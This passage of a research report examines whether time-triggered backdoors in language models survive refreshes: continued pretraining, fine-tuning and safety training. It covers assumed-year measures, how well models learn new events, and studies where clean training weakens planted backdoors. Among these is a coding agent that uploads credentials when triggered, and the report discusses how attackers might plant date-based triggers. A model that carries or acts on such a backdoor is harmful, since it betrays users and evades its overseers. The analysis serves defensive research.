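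During pretraining, the answers varied widely. The smaller OLMo2 model's average answer fell from 2015 at the end of the first stage to 2011 at the end of the second, when the standard deviation across the prompts was 15 years. The larger model stayed at 2016. The chosen year had a probability of only about 4 to 6 per cent. The change of data moved the associative year forward by two years, but it did not move the declarative year forward in either model.

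After supervised fine-tuning, both models gave 2023 on all ten prompts, and the probability of that answer rose to 60 per cent in the smaller model and 52.5 per cent in the larger one. Later post-training hardly changed the year. However, other answers still had a combined probability of at least 40 per cent in each model. If a backdoor responds to the whole distribution, it might treat some undated requests as belonging to a later year even though the model usually answers 2023.

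Fine-tuning could have fixed the year at 2023 because it teaches the model to answer questions or because its examples contain dates. To separate these effects, the researchers retrained the smaller model on altered data. In one version they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 per cent of the data and no years. The resulting model answered 2021 on every prompt that yielded a year. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answer consistent, but the model gave 2021 a probability of only 19 per cent, and the same procedure with the dates left in had produced 2023.

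The other versions added a constant to every number between 1000 and 9999, so a shift of +6 turned "2023" into "2029". In seven of the eight models trained this way, the declarative year matched the target, and in the eighth it was off by one year. The dates in the fine-tuning examples thus largely determine which year the model reports.

### Forward and backward shifts

The same eight models provide some of the best evidence on whether the associative year can change after pretraining. The table compares the year-shifted models with an unshifted model whose system prompt named the target year.

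| Target year | Declarative year, shifted data | Associative year, shifted data | Associative year, system prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 2022 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 | 2024 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 2030 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 2023 |

Van Adrichem and colleagues describe the shifted fine-tuning as a failure because the associative year matched the target in only one of eight models. That is fair if the aim is to set any chosen year, but the result looks different for a refresh, which always moves a model forwards, usually by a year or two.

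All four backward shifts left the associative year at 2020, whether the target was 2017 or 1988. The 2017 model's error of only three years therefore doesn't show that its shift worked. The forward shifts worked much better, except for the 200-year shift, which had no visible effect. The six-year shift reached its target of 2029 exactly, the 18-year shift came within a year of its target, and the 35-year shift came within eight.

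A plausible explanation for the difference, which the experiment doesn't establish, is that pretraining text contains a great many sentences that put 2005 in the past. A short round of fine-tuning would have to overcome them to make 2005 look like the future. Pretraining text contains far fewer sentences about 2027, so there is less to overcome. A refresh on text up to June 2025 only has to make 2024 look like the past, which is easier than making a past year look like the future.

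The forward shifts were imperfect, however. The researchers also scored how well each model's tenses fitted the target across every year from 1900 to 2250, using cross-entropy, which rises as the model puts more probability on the wrong tense. The models shifted to 2029, 2041 and 2058 scored 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52, all worse than the 0.69 that a model would score by giving past and future equal probability in every year (assuming natural logarithms). The associative year is by definition the first year in which the tense flips, so these models favoured the past tense in all earlier years, which was nearly always right. Most of the error must come from later years, where they often still favoured the past. The model with an associative year of 2040 therefore had no clear boundary between past and future, and a backdoor that relied on one might behave erratically.

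Shifted data also differs from real new text. The procedure changes numbers that aren't years, and it attaches later dates to events the model has already learned with earlier dates. In a refresh, later dates appear with later events, and the verb tenses fit the dates. This might make the associative year easier to change, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

### Moving one year without the other

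A system prompt is the simplest way to tell a model the date. One version of the small OLMo2 model was fine-tuned with "The current year is 2023" in its prompts. When van Adrichem and colleagues replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250, the declarative year matched the prompt 94.6 per cent of the time, with an average error of less than half a year. The associative year matched only 1.7 per cent of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Without this fine-tuning, the match rates were 50.7 per cent for the declarative year and 1.4 per cent for the associative year.

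These rates understate what a prompt could do to a backdoor, because a trigger with a 2025 threshold doesn't require the model's year to match the prompt's exactly. Of the four prompts in the table that named a year after 2025, two moved the associative year past the threshold, to 2029 or 2030. The prompt naming 2029 moved both years to 2029. With so few cases and no clear pattern (the prompt naming 2041 gave only 2024), these shifts may be partly luck.

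Other models also vary a good deal. With the prompt alone, the associative year matched the target 15.7 per cent of the time in OLMo2-7B and 53.3 per cent of the time in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba. Size doesn't explain the difference, since in two smaller Qwen3.5 models the associative year matched only about 1 per cent of the time, even though the declarative year followed the prompt every time. Nobody has published figures for the much larger models that most people use.

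Weight editing, which makes small, targeted changes to the numbers stored in a few layers, separated the declarative year from the associative year most clearly. When the researchers edited the small OLMo2 model to complete "The current year is" with a new year, the declarative year matched all eight target years, but the associative year stayed between 2020 and 2023. When they edited the links between years and verb tenses, the associative year came within six years of every target, while the declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

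### Evidence inside the model

If the model stored the current year in one place, an edit there should affect both tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for such a place in OLMo2-7B. For the tense task, they ran the model on two prompts with different years, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2050, there". They used training to find a single direction in the model's internal state, then copied the component along that direction from one run into the other at the last token of the year. The predicted tense followed the copied year.

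They found a direction that worked from layer 4 to layer 22. A randomly chosen direction gave the expected tense in only 14 per cent of cases, which is the share of pairs where both years required the same tense. The method never succeeded in a model with random weights, so it wasn't simply forcing the expected answer. In the early layers, numbers from sums such as "4 - 3 + 1741" worked almost as well as real years, but their effect faded in later layers. So the model seems to retrieve a tense for a written number much as it retrieves a fact about a named person.

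The researchers found no such consistent pattern in the declarative task. They switched off parts of the computation, a few layers at a time, while the model completed four kinds of prompt, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The words and layers that mattered most changed with the phrasing, and often the first word mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. A common pathway could still exist, and this test was coarser than the copying experiment. But the result agrees with the weight edits, and together they make it unlikely that a single stored year drives both tasks.

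### Which stage of training should move which trigger

A refresh alone should therefore move a trigger that depends on the associative year. A trigger that depends on the declarative year should follow the dates in the post-training data or the system prompt. These are inferences, because none of these experiments involved a backdoor. The table applies them to the worked example, in which the original model behaves as if it were 2023.

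| What the developer does | Associative year | Declarative year |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshes the base model, then repeats the old post-training | Moves forward, perhaps not as far as 2025 | Stays near 2023 |
| Refreshes the base model, then post-trains on examples dated 2025 | Moves forward | Moves to about 2025 |
| Keeps the old base model, post-trains on examples dated 2025 | May move forward | Moves to about 2025 |
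| Only adds "The current year is 2025" to the system prompt | Moves in some models, hardly in others | Usually moves to 2025 |

A developer who repeats the old post-training might see no change in a backdoor tied to the declarative year and conclude that the refresh was harmless. The hidden behaviour could then appear months later, when somebody updates the fine-tuning examples. The forward shifts in the third row suggest that recent dates in post-training data could move both years even without a refresh, so skipping continued pretraining doesn't necessarily prevent activation.

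The table leaves out developers who train a finished assistant directly on new text and do no further post-training. Continued pretraining can change such a model's default answers. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), a short run on dated records about people, with the recent ones in chronological order, raised an instruction-tuned Gemma model's accuracy on undated questions about current facts from 42 to 98 per cent. Ordinary web text would probably have a smaller effect, because those records had timestamps and the questions covered the same kind of material. Its effect on the declarative year is hard to predict. It might leave the fine-tuned answer unchanged or bring back some of the scatter seen in base models.

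The way an attacker plants the backdoor may also affect which year it uses. The model's assumed year hardly changes during a short fine-tuning run, so undated examples can't teach it to behave differently in 2023 and 2025. An attacker would more likely write different dates in the training prompts and hope that the model later treats its own assumed year like a written one. In most of the models tested, a written date changes the declarative year far more reliably than the associative one. If such a backdoor carried over to undated requests at all, it would therefore more plausibly depend on the declarative year. In that case, the dates in the post-training data would matter more than the refresh.

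### A backdoor might use neither year

One of the two measured years comes from asking the model for the date, and the other from a task in which the model maps a written year to a tense. The request "Write a login form" neither asks for the date nor contains a year, so a model could process it without using any representation of the present, even if its associative and declarative years were both 2025. If so, a backdoor meant to depend on the assumed year would never fire on undated requests, however far a refresh moved both measures.

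The backdoor could instead depend on some other sign of the date, such as recent events. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to recover the current year from facts, with poor results. They asked about 18 recurring events, such as the host of the latest Winter Olympics, in three phrasings each. The two OLMo2 base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff in only 4 per cent of cases, and an answer that had been correct earlier in 81 per cent. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer more than half the questions. In a separate test, prompts such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028, still mostly produced continuations in the past tense. If a trigger depended on facts like these, the current year they implied would be imprecise and several years earlier than 2023. Whether continued pretraining would bring it up to date depends on how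 well the model learns new events, which is a separate question from what year the model takes it to be.

Asking models to compare years gives another estimate of the year they take as the present. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate the similarity of pairs of years, covering every year from 1525 to 2524. They reasoned that a model, like a person, should distinguish neighbouring years most sharply near its own present. That point was 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B. The smaller Llama 3.1-8B has an associative year of 2022. Li and colleagues warn that other influences affect these estimates, and they used 2025 as a fixed reference point in the rest of their analysis. Even so, the twelve-year gap within one model family is a reason to be cautious about saying that a model assumes one particular year.

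Some parts of models also handle time without representing the present. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) identified a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, that help models recall facts tied to a year. Switching them off lowered the average probability of the correct year-specific answer from 29.7 to 25.6 per cent in a Llama 2 model and from 35.4 to 26.0 per cent in Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, but hardly affected recall of facts that don't change over time. The heads also responded to descriptions such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". A backdoor could use these heads, but they work on a time mentioned in the prompt, so they are more relevant to a stated-date trigger than to an undated request.

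Other work has tried to change a model's period by altering its internal state. *Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) could make a model write like an earlier century, shifting the ideas it expressed as well as its vocabulary. Its periods are too broad to help here, since "Modern" English runs from 1700 to the present. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) found about 40 internal features for each year from 2020 to 2024, but amplifying them changed the probabilities of answers by only 0.002 to 0.011. The paper suggests that its method was too imprecise, because it added the year at almost every word of the prompt and left the original time phrase in place. There is no known way yet to move a model from 2023 to 2025 by altering its internal state, so researchers can't easily imitate a refresh and test whether a backdoor responds.

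A backdoor could also depend on when the model learned about something rather than when it happened. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six successive stages and found that its activations for material from those stages lay roughly in order along a straight line. A refresh would put everything it contains at the recent end, including old pages that the crawler had collected again. A trigger based on this signal could therefore react to a page from 2015, and measuring the model's associative and declarative years would not reveal this.

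Recent text differs from older text in more than its dates. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that web text used for pretraining changes steadily from year to year in document length, grammar, subject matter and meaning. A model that learns those changes could use many of them as signs of a later period. Measuring the associative and declarative years before and after a refresh takes little effort and is worth doing, but if both reach 2025 and the model still writes sound code, the backdoor may be gone or it may never have depended on those years.

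## How far a refresh makes new events familiar

An unfamiliar-event trigger stops responding to an event only if the refresh teaches the model about that event. The worked example assumed that the model learned everything in its new text, so the March 2025 headline about Mark Carney no longer set off the backdoor. In real refreshes, models seem to learn much less of the new text.

### What six refreshed models learned

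Öncel and colleagues tested their six models on Daily Oracle, a collection of true/false and four-option questions drawn from daily news between January 2020 and June 2025. They scored the answers with Macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model gains little by always giving the same answer. The score rose by an average of 0.043 on events after the models' original cutoffs, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.031). However, one model got slightly worse, and retraining two of the models changed their scores by up to 0.015.

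For each model, the table shows the gain, the percentage of questions about new events that the model answered correctly only after the refresh ("learned"), and the percentage it answered correctly only before the refresh ("lost").

| Model | Original training tokens per parameter | Gain in Macro-F1 | True/false: learned / lost | Multiple choice: learned / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | 25.3 / 13.1 | 11.8 / 6.0 |
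| Llama 3.1-8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 16.0 / 14.2 | 5.2 / 2.1 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | 20.6 / 15.6 | 6.2 / 1.5 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | 21.5 / 16.7 | 11.3 / 8.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | 18.1 / 13.2 | 8.8 / 2.4 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | 10.7 / 11.8 | 2.3 / 1.1 |

A model that is unsure about a true/false question may switch its answer after almost any change to its weights, so many of the changed answers are probably guesses that came out differently. The exact percentages are also doubtful. The percentage learned minus the percentage lost should equal the change in accuracy. For OLMo2-7B on true/false questions about older events, that difference is 16.7 points, but the paper's accuracy figures show a rise of about 7 points.

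Apart from Llama 3.1-8B, the models with fewer original training tokens per parameter gained more. With only six models, that correlation is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.16). If it holds more widely, a refresh would leave more events unfamiliar to models originally trained on more tokens per parameter.

Training on more text made little difference. Öncel and colleagues tried a larger, less strictly filtered collection of 40 billion tokens on three of the models, and two scored the same as with 6 billion. Training Gemma on the smaller collection seven times barely helped either.

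### Better scores on events the models never read about

Even the gain of 0.043 overstates what the models learned about new events. Öncel and colleagues wrote more questions from pages published after their last training crawl, so the training text could not have reported the events. The refreshed models still improved on these questions by 0.028 on average, and on questions about events from before their original cutoffs by 0.027. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from more general improvements, such as handling news questions better or knowing more of the background.

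A smaller experiment shows this more clearly. Öncel and colleagues refreshed Llama 3.2-3B in three rounds, using crawls from the first half of 2024, then the second half, then the first half of 2025. Its scores on questions about the first half of 2025 were:

- before any refresh: 0.507
- after the first round: 0.566
- after the second round: 0.576
- after the third round: 0.589

Most of the improvement came before training on any text from 2025. The 2025 text added only 0.013, which is within the variation between repeated runs. This result comes from one model in a family that gained relatively little, so OLMo2-7B may well have learned more.

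The choice of text partly explains the weak result. The refresh used educational web pages rather than news, and only about 1 per cent of the Daily Oracle questions came from articles in the smaller training collection. But when Öncel and colleagues wrote questions from articles that were in the collection, the gains were about the same. They take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorised pages. It also suggests that a model can train on an article without learning much of what it reports, which matters for time-triggered backdoors.

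### Answering a question and recognising a headline

An unfamiliar-event trigger depends on whether a headline looks familiar to the model, and accuracy on news questions is only a proxy for that. It can overstate familiarity, because a model can guess or reason its way to the right answer. Before any refresh, the six models correctly answered 38 to 50 per cent of the four-option questions about new events, where random guessing would get 25 per cent.

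Accuracy can also underestimate how familiar an event is. A model that has seen Carney described as prime minister many times might still give the wrong date for when he took office, even though a headline about his swearing-in would contain nothing surprising. If the trigger depends on surprise rather than recall, the refresh could stop it from firing on events that the model can't answer questions about.

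A more direct test would compare the probability the model assigns to the words of a headline before and after the refresh. Names and offices would be the most useful words to check, since the rest of a headline is often predictable. The tester would also need headlines from after the new cutoff as a control, because a refresh may make all news text easier to predict. The test might still miss the signal that a particular backdoor uses.

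### Why old knowledge mostly survived

The refreshed models scored better on older events, even though new training might be expected to overwrite old knowledge. Öncel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the many revisited pages in their crawls, which meant the models kept training on text much like their original training text.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, found marked forgetting in a longer experiment. They trained models on a web crawl from May 2013, then updated them on each of the next 113 monthly crawls, up to July 2024. When each update used only the new month's text, a 3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on earlier months averaged about 8.5 per cent higher than that of a model trained from scratch on text from all the months. Using older text for half of each update reduced the difference to under 1 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that repeating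 old data is essential for retaining performance on older web text.

Repeated web pages can't fully explain why the two studies differ, because neither removed pages that recurred from one crawl to the next. However, Li and colleagues covered eleven years, and a crawl from 2024 probably shares much less with one from 2013 than with one from 2023. Öncel and colleagues covered sixteen months, and in their three-round experiment the score on older events barely changed, from 0.536 before the refresh to 0.535 after it.

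The studies also measured different things. Perplexity on whole web pages gets worse when a model forgets an old page layout or style of writing, even if it remembers the facts. In another test, Li and colleagues scored only the proper nouns in Wikipedia text, and models trained without old data did about as well as those trained with it. A developer who refreshes a model once or twice on general web text can therefore expect it to keep most of what it knows about older events.

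If continued pretraining makes the model forget a minor event from 2019, the model might start to treat a headline about that event as new, and the headline could then activate a backdoor that it didn't activate before. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests for this.

### Replay and learning rate

Adding old training text to the new is called replay. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) measured its effect in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of English text, then continued on 300 billion tokens from a newer English collection. Without replay, the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) on the original text rose from 2.17 to 2.44. With 5 per cent replay, it rose only to 2.23. Loss on the new text was nearly the same with replay (2.51) as without (2.50).

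Forgetting was much worse when the new text was German. Without replay, the loss on the original English text reached 3.56. An ordinary refresh in the same language is a much milder change, which is another reason to expect it to leave most of the old model intact.

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining and can raise it again for a refresh. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a higher peak rate helped the model adapt to the new text but made it forget more of the old. Öncel and colleagues tried nine rates on Gemma and found that its score on news questions was highest at 0.00003. At 0.0003, the gain had disappeared.

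A low learning rate limits changes throughout the model, including changes to behaviour that nobody is testing, while replay preserves what the old text teaches. If an attacker hid poisoned documents in the original pretraining text, replaying that text could include some of them and teach the backdoor again. This would not happen if the attacker planted the backdoor during later fine-tuning, because the replayed text would contain no examples of it.

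A cautious refresh may therefore be the least effective kind against a backdoor triggered by unfamiliar events. With a low learning rate, the model learns fewer new events and changes less overall, so more events can still activate the trigger and the hidden behaviour may be more likely to survive. Heavy replay also leaves less training for new events unless the developer makes the refresh longer.

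The best amount of replay also varies by subject. In Li and colleagues' tests, replay helped models with mathematics questions and the documentation for NumPy, a programming library from the 1990s. It hurt them on Stack Overflow programming questions and the documentation for PyTorch, released in 2016, because it gave them more text from before PyTorch existed. The same refresh could therefore leave a model up to date in one subject and behind in another.

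### Why recent events take longer to learn

A model's knowledge can be sparse even for events before its cutoff. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) pretrained two 6-billion-parameter models, one on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order and the other on crawls from 2020 to 2024 shuffled together, which is the usual practice. They then asked the models about facts that change over time, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets in a given year.

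The shuffled model did best on older years, and several openly available models were also weaker on recent facts from before their cutoffs. Fabre and colleagues suggest this may be because web pages have repeated older facts more often. The model trained on the crawls in order was more up to date, but it forgot some older history, according to the lay summary of *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. The two models' crawls covered different years, so the comparison is imperfect.

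These results suggest that an unfamiliar-event trigger may never have had a sharp boundary at the original cutoff. Some events from autumn 2023 could be unfamiliar to a model with a December 2023 cutoff, and the backdoor could fire on them before any refresh. Fabre and colleagues tested only the top fifth of subjects by Wikipedia page views, among those that passed their other filters. Less prominent subjects are probably even less familiar.

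A refresh resembles date-ordered training because the newest text comes last, which should help the model learn recent facts. But Fabre and colleagues used about 315 billion tokens for each year, roughly 70 times the yearly amount in Öncel and colleagues' collection. A short refresh can't be expected to make a model as up to date as Fabre and colleagues' model.

A model may also learn from later refreshes about events it missed in earlier ones. On the Wikipedia test, Li and colleagues found that a model's performance on a given month often peaked years after it had trained on that month's crawl. People keep writing about important events online long after they happen. The Carney headline might therefore still trigger the backdoor after a refresh that ends in June 2025 but not after one that ends in 2026.

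### Text that looks new without reporting anything new

Text from a later period can look different even when it mentions no recent event. To measure this, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of web text and tested it on every other year. The extra loss from training on year s and testing on year t is

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

where L(s,t) is the loss of the model trained on year s when it reads text from year t. Subtracting L(t,t) allows for the fact that some years are harder to predict than others. The extra loss grew smoothly as the years moved further apart, and it grew faster when the test year was later than the training year.

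Some changes in web text have little to do with events. Common Crawl, the source of all three collections in the study, expanded its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled. Text that appears to be AI-written also became much more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A page about a medieval cathedral could therefore look recent because of its writing style or how a crawler found it.

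A backdoor trained on old and new articles might respond to differences in style instead of to unfamiliar events. A refresh would probably teach the model a period's style faster than its events, since thousands of documents share the style while a minor event might appear in two or three. Style also changes gradually, so articles from September 2025 should look much like the June 2025 articles at the end of the new text. The refresh could then weaken the trigger even on articles about events the model has never seen. The effect should be smaller for headlines, which are too short to show much style.

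### Whether the new knowledge lasts through post-training

Öncel and colleagues gave the original and refreshed versions of two models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Afterwards, the refreshed OLMo2-7B was still more accurate on new events than the original, scoring 59 per cent compared with 52 per cent on true/false questions and 46 per cent compared with 45 per cent on multiple choice.

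The paper describes the same pattern for Llama 3.1-8B, but its detailed scores are mixed. After supervised fine-tuning, one refreshed version scored higher than the original on multiple-choice questions about new events (Macro-F1 of 0.41 vs. 0.37) but lower on true/false questions (0.43 vs. 0.52). Preference training then helped OLMo2-7B and slightly hurt Llama.

So post-training does not necessarily remove what a model learns from a refresh, though two models are too few to tell when it will. These scores may also understate how much recognition survives, because post-training can change how a model answers a question without making the event unfamiliar again.

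### Where the trigger would still fire

The evidence suggests that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar events is blurred and moves unevenly, rather than jumping from December 2023 to June 2025. The table gives the likely effect of the worked example's refresh on different headlines, assuming that the backdoor responds to unfamiliar events and that its link to the behaviour stays intact. These effects are inferences, since none of the refreshed models had a backdoor.

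| Headline | Likely effect of the refresh |
|---|---|
| Major event with months of coverage in the new text | The trigger fires much less often |
| Minor event from the same months | The trigger fires nearly as often as before |
| Event from the last weeks of the new text | The trigger fires somewhat less often, and may stop after a later refresh |
| Event after the new text ends | The trigger usually still fires, but familiar style or background may weaken it |
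| Minor event from shortly before the original cutoff | The trigger may have fired before the refresh and may still do so |

The mix of headlines in a test will therefore affect the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 100 headlines from the refresh period report major events and 70 report minor ones. Before the refresh, the model treats 90 per cent of the major events and 95 per cent of the minor ones as unfamiliar. Afterwards, those shares fall to 30 and 85 per cent. If the backdoor fires every time an event seems unfamiliar, its firing rate falls from about 94 to 69 per cent overall, but from 90 to 30 per cent on major events. A tester who used only famous events might conclude that the backdoor had largely gone, even though events that seemed unfamiliar still triggered the hidden behaviour every time.

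## Whether further clean training erases a backdoor

A headline about an unfamiliar event sets off the hidden behaviour only if the link between trigger and behaviour survives continued pretraining. The formula for the firing rate represents this link as s, the chance of the behaviour when the model treats the trigger condition as met. Researchers have studied how such links weaken by further training backdoored models on clean data, which contain neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. None of them used a temporal trigger, so their results apply to dates and news only by analogy.

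### The argument for gradual erasure

The idea that routine updates gradually erase a backdoor comes partly from work on image classifiers. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) pointed out that most backdoor research treated trained models as fixed, although developers keep updating them as incoming data change. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits or everyday objects, and planted three types of backdoor that made a network mislabel any image with a particular pattern or distortion. The triggers were unrelated to time and initially worked in at least 99 per cent of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned each network on a series of new, clean image sets, each rotated or recoloured slightly more than the last. All three types of backdoor gradually faded, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same.

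Li and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much clean training this should take. With a suitably shrinking learning rate, the number of steps is

N = αγ_p / (ε[ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b])

Here α is the poisoned share of the original training data, and ε is how close the weights must come to those of a model trained only on clean data. The σ terms are lower limits on the curvature of the loss for poisoned data (subscript p) and clean data (subscript b), and γ_p is an upper limit on that curvature for poisoned data. Heavier poisoning therefore takes more steps to undo, and halving ε doubles the number of steps.

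The theorem assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, so clean training can only lead to the clean model. A neural network's loss doesn't have this shape. Two sets of weights, one with a backdoor and one without, can predict clean text equally well, in which case clean training doesn't push the model from one to the other.

The formula also fits language models poorly when α is tiny. It implies that clean training should very quickly erase a backdoor planted with a very small share of poisoned data. But Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 5 poisoned batches in a training run of 143,000 batches, and it still worked some of the time after 995 clean batches.

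### Continued pretraining on clean text

That result comes from experiments on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words, a trigger unrelated to time. In the main experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining from the halfway point and mixed in poisoned text until the attack succeeded almost every time. They then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. Each step used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the clean training came to about 3.6 billion tokens.

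Attack success fell slowly during further clean training. All three versions of the backdoor started near 100 per cent, but how quickly each faded depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. One version faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, or about 6.3 billion tokens, so a developer who measured both early in a refresh could have misjudged which would last longer. Souly and colleagues draw no general rule from these three cases.

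The run with five poisoned batches began near the end of pretraining, and its 995 clean steps amounted to about 2.1 billion tokens. Attack success declined roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training:

A(T) ≈ a − b·log₁₀(T)

where A is the attack success rate, T is the number of clean tokens, a is a constant and b is the number of percentage points lost each time T grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent as T goes from 0.2 billion to 2 billion. It would then take 20 billion tokens to reach 40 per cent. Extending a refresh from 6 billion tokens to 40 billion would lower the rate by only about 16 points. The pattern must break down eventually, because a rate can't go below zero, and nobody has checked whether it holds as far as 40 billion tokens.

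Souly and colleagues kept the learning rate at the lowest value in the original schedule, so each step changed the weights very little. Their clean text also came from the model's original training collection, whereas a refresh contains new material. Both choices probably affected how quickly the backdoor faded.

Just after the poisoning, the model in this run also switched to German after some phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected most of those mistakes, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. If a temporal trigger behaved the same way, a model that had misbehaved on some dates shortly before its threshold might misbehave only on dates past it after continued pretraining. Someone searching for the backdoor with approximate triggers would then be less likely to find it.

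*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reports that a much shorter run, 20 steps of training on clean web text, left attack success unchanged. Each step used 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 84 million tokens. The six models tested had 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and each had up to eight planted backdoors. The hidden behaviours included changing language, writing in capitals and repeating a fixed sentence. Each trigger was a string of three unusual words unrelated to time.

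This control run resembles a refresh in other ways. It used a learning rate of 0.00003, which gave Öncel and colleagues their best score on news questions with Gemma. The text used to plant the backdoors came from a mid-2025 web crawl. If the clean text did too, the run was a very small refresh for Llama 3.1, whose cutoff is December 2023. But the run was meant to show that the backdoors would not fade by themselves during an equally short removal run, and it can't show that they would survive billions of tokens.

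### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean examples has produced much larger drops in attack success. Zhan and colleagues tested three Qwen coding agents that uploaded a credentials file in all 100 test cases when the "TEST MODE" comment appeared. That trigger isn't temporal either. After they fine-tuned the agents on records of successful software repairs, attack success fell to 8 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent in the 7-billion one and 7 per cent in the 30-billion one.

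The training consisted of 3,000 updates on eight records each, with at most 32,768 tokens per record, or at most about 790 million tokens in total. Only the words the agent had written counted towards the loss. This training used far less text than the Pythia experiment but removed far more of the backdoor. A likely reason is that every record showed an agent choosing its next command, which is when the backdoor acts, while ordinary web pages rarely contain anything similar.

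The result for the largest model calls for some caution because planting the backdoor had cut the model's success rate on a standard set of software tasks from 33.7 to 6.7 per cent. A developer would probably notice such a large drop, and a backdoor that did less damage might respond differently to fine-tuning.

More training on the same records soon stopped helping. Another 3,100 updates lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20 to 17 per cent. Two further runs started from a version saved near the end of that training. In one, 800 updates on the same records left the rate at 16 per cent. In the other, 3,100 updates on records the model had never seen lowered it to 2 per cent. The run on new records was also longer, and those records showed failed repairs, so the comparison isn't clean. It does suggest that new data weakens a backdoor more than repeated data, perhaps because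 a model that already predicts its examples well has little left to learn from them. If so, revisited pages in a web crawl could make a refresh less effective against a backdoor than one would expect from its token count.

Even with 2 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent. Attack success also rose and fell during fine-tuning, so a single measurement might be taken at a low point.

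Zhan and colleagues got very different results with an earlier split of their data, in which the sets used for planting the backdoor, testing it and fine-tuning partly overlapped. With the same training recipe, 40 per cent of attacks still succeeded on the 7-billion-parameter model and 49 per cent on the 3-billion-parameter one. Changing the split changed the smaller model's result by 41 percentage points, compared with a one-point difference between models that differed tenfold in size in the main experiment.

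Enough clean fine-tuning can bring a backdoor's measured success rate close to zero. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant to comply with harmful requests when they were followed by a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these clean examples, the attack almost never worked, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

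### Training that contradicts the hidden behaviour

Souly and colleagues also tested a simple imitation of safety training on their language-switching models. They treated answering in German as bad behaviour, so a well-aligned model should answer in English even when asked a question in German. Fine-tuning Pythia on 2,000 such examples cut attack success almost to zero, with or without general instruction training beforehand. Pythia reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the examples held at most about 4 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the clean text that had only slowly weakened the same kind of backdoor.

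The result was weaker for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where further training on at least 100 examples brought the attack success rate below 30 per cent but not to zero. Souly and colleagues had planted that backdoor through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which probably changes only a small number of added weights. They suggest this may have made the backdoor easier to remove.

These examples didn't contain the trigger, but they worked because they trained the model against the hidden behaviour in general. A developer who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can't choose such examples deliberately, though ordinary safety training may include some by chance.

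An earlier study fits this explanation. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then gave them supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four attacks were backdoors, none with a temporal trigger. Two of these still had a measurable effect after the later training, one making the model produce gibberish and the other making it repeat its prompt. The fourth attack, which made the model favour a product or a false claim, also persisted, but it had no trigger and so wasn't a backdoor.

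The backdoor that failed was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests, which safety training teaches a model to refuse. Safety examples rarely teach a model not to produce gibberish, and in some models the gibberish attack still worked on up to 100 per cent of triggered prompts after all the post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001 per cent of the pretraining text was poisoned.

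For a model that writes insecure code from 2025 onwards, later training on many examples of secure code would help most. General web text would help less, and safety training about violence or abuse might have little effect. This is an inference, because nobody has compared these kinds of training on the same backdoor.

### Reinforcement learning

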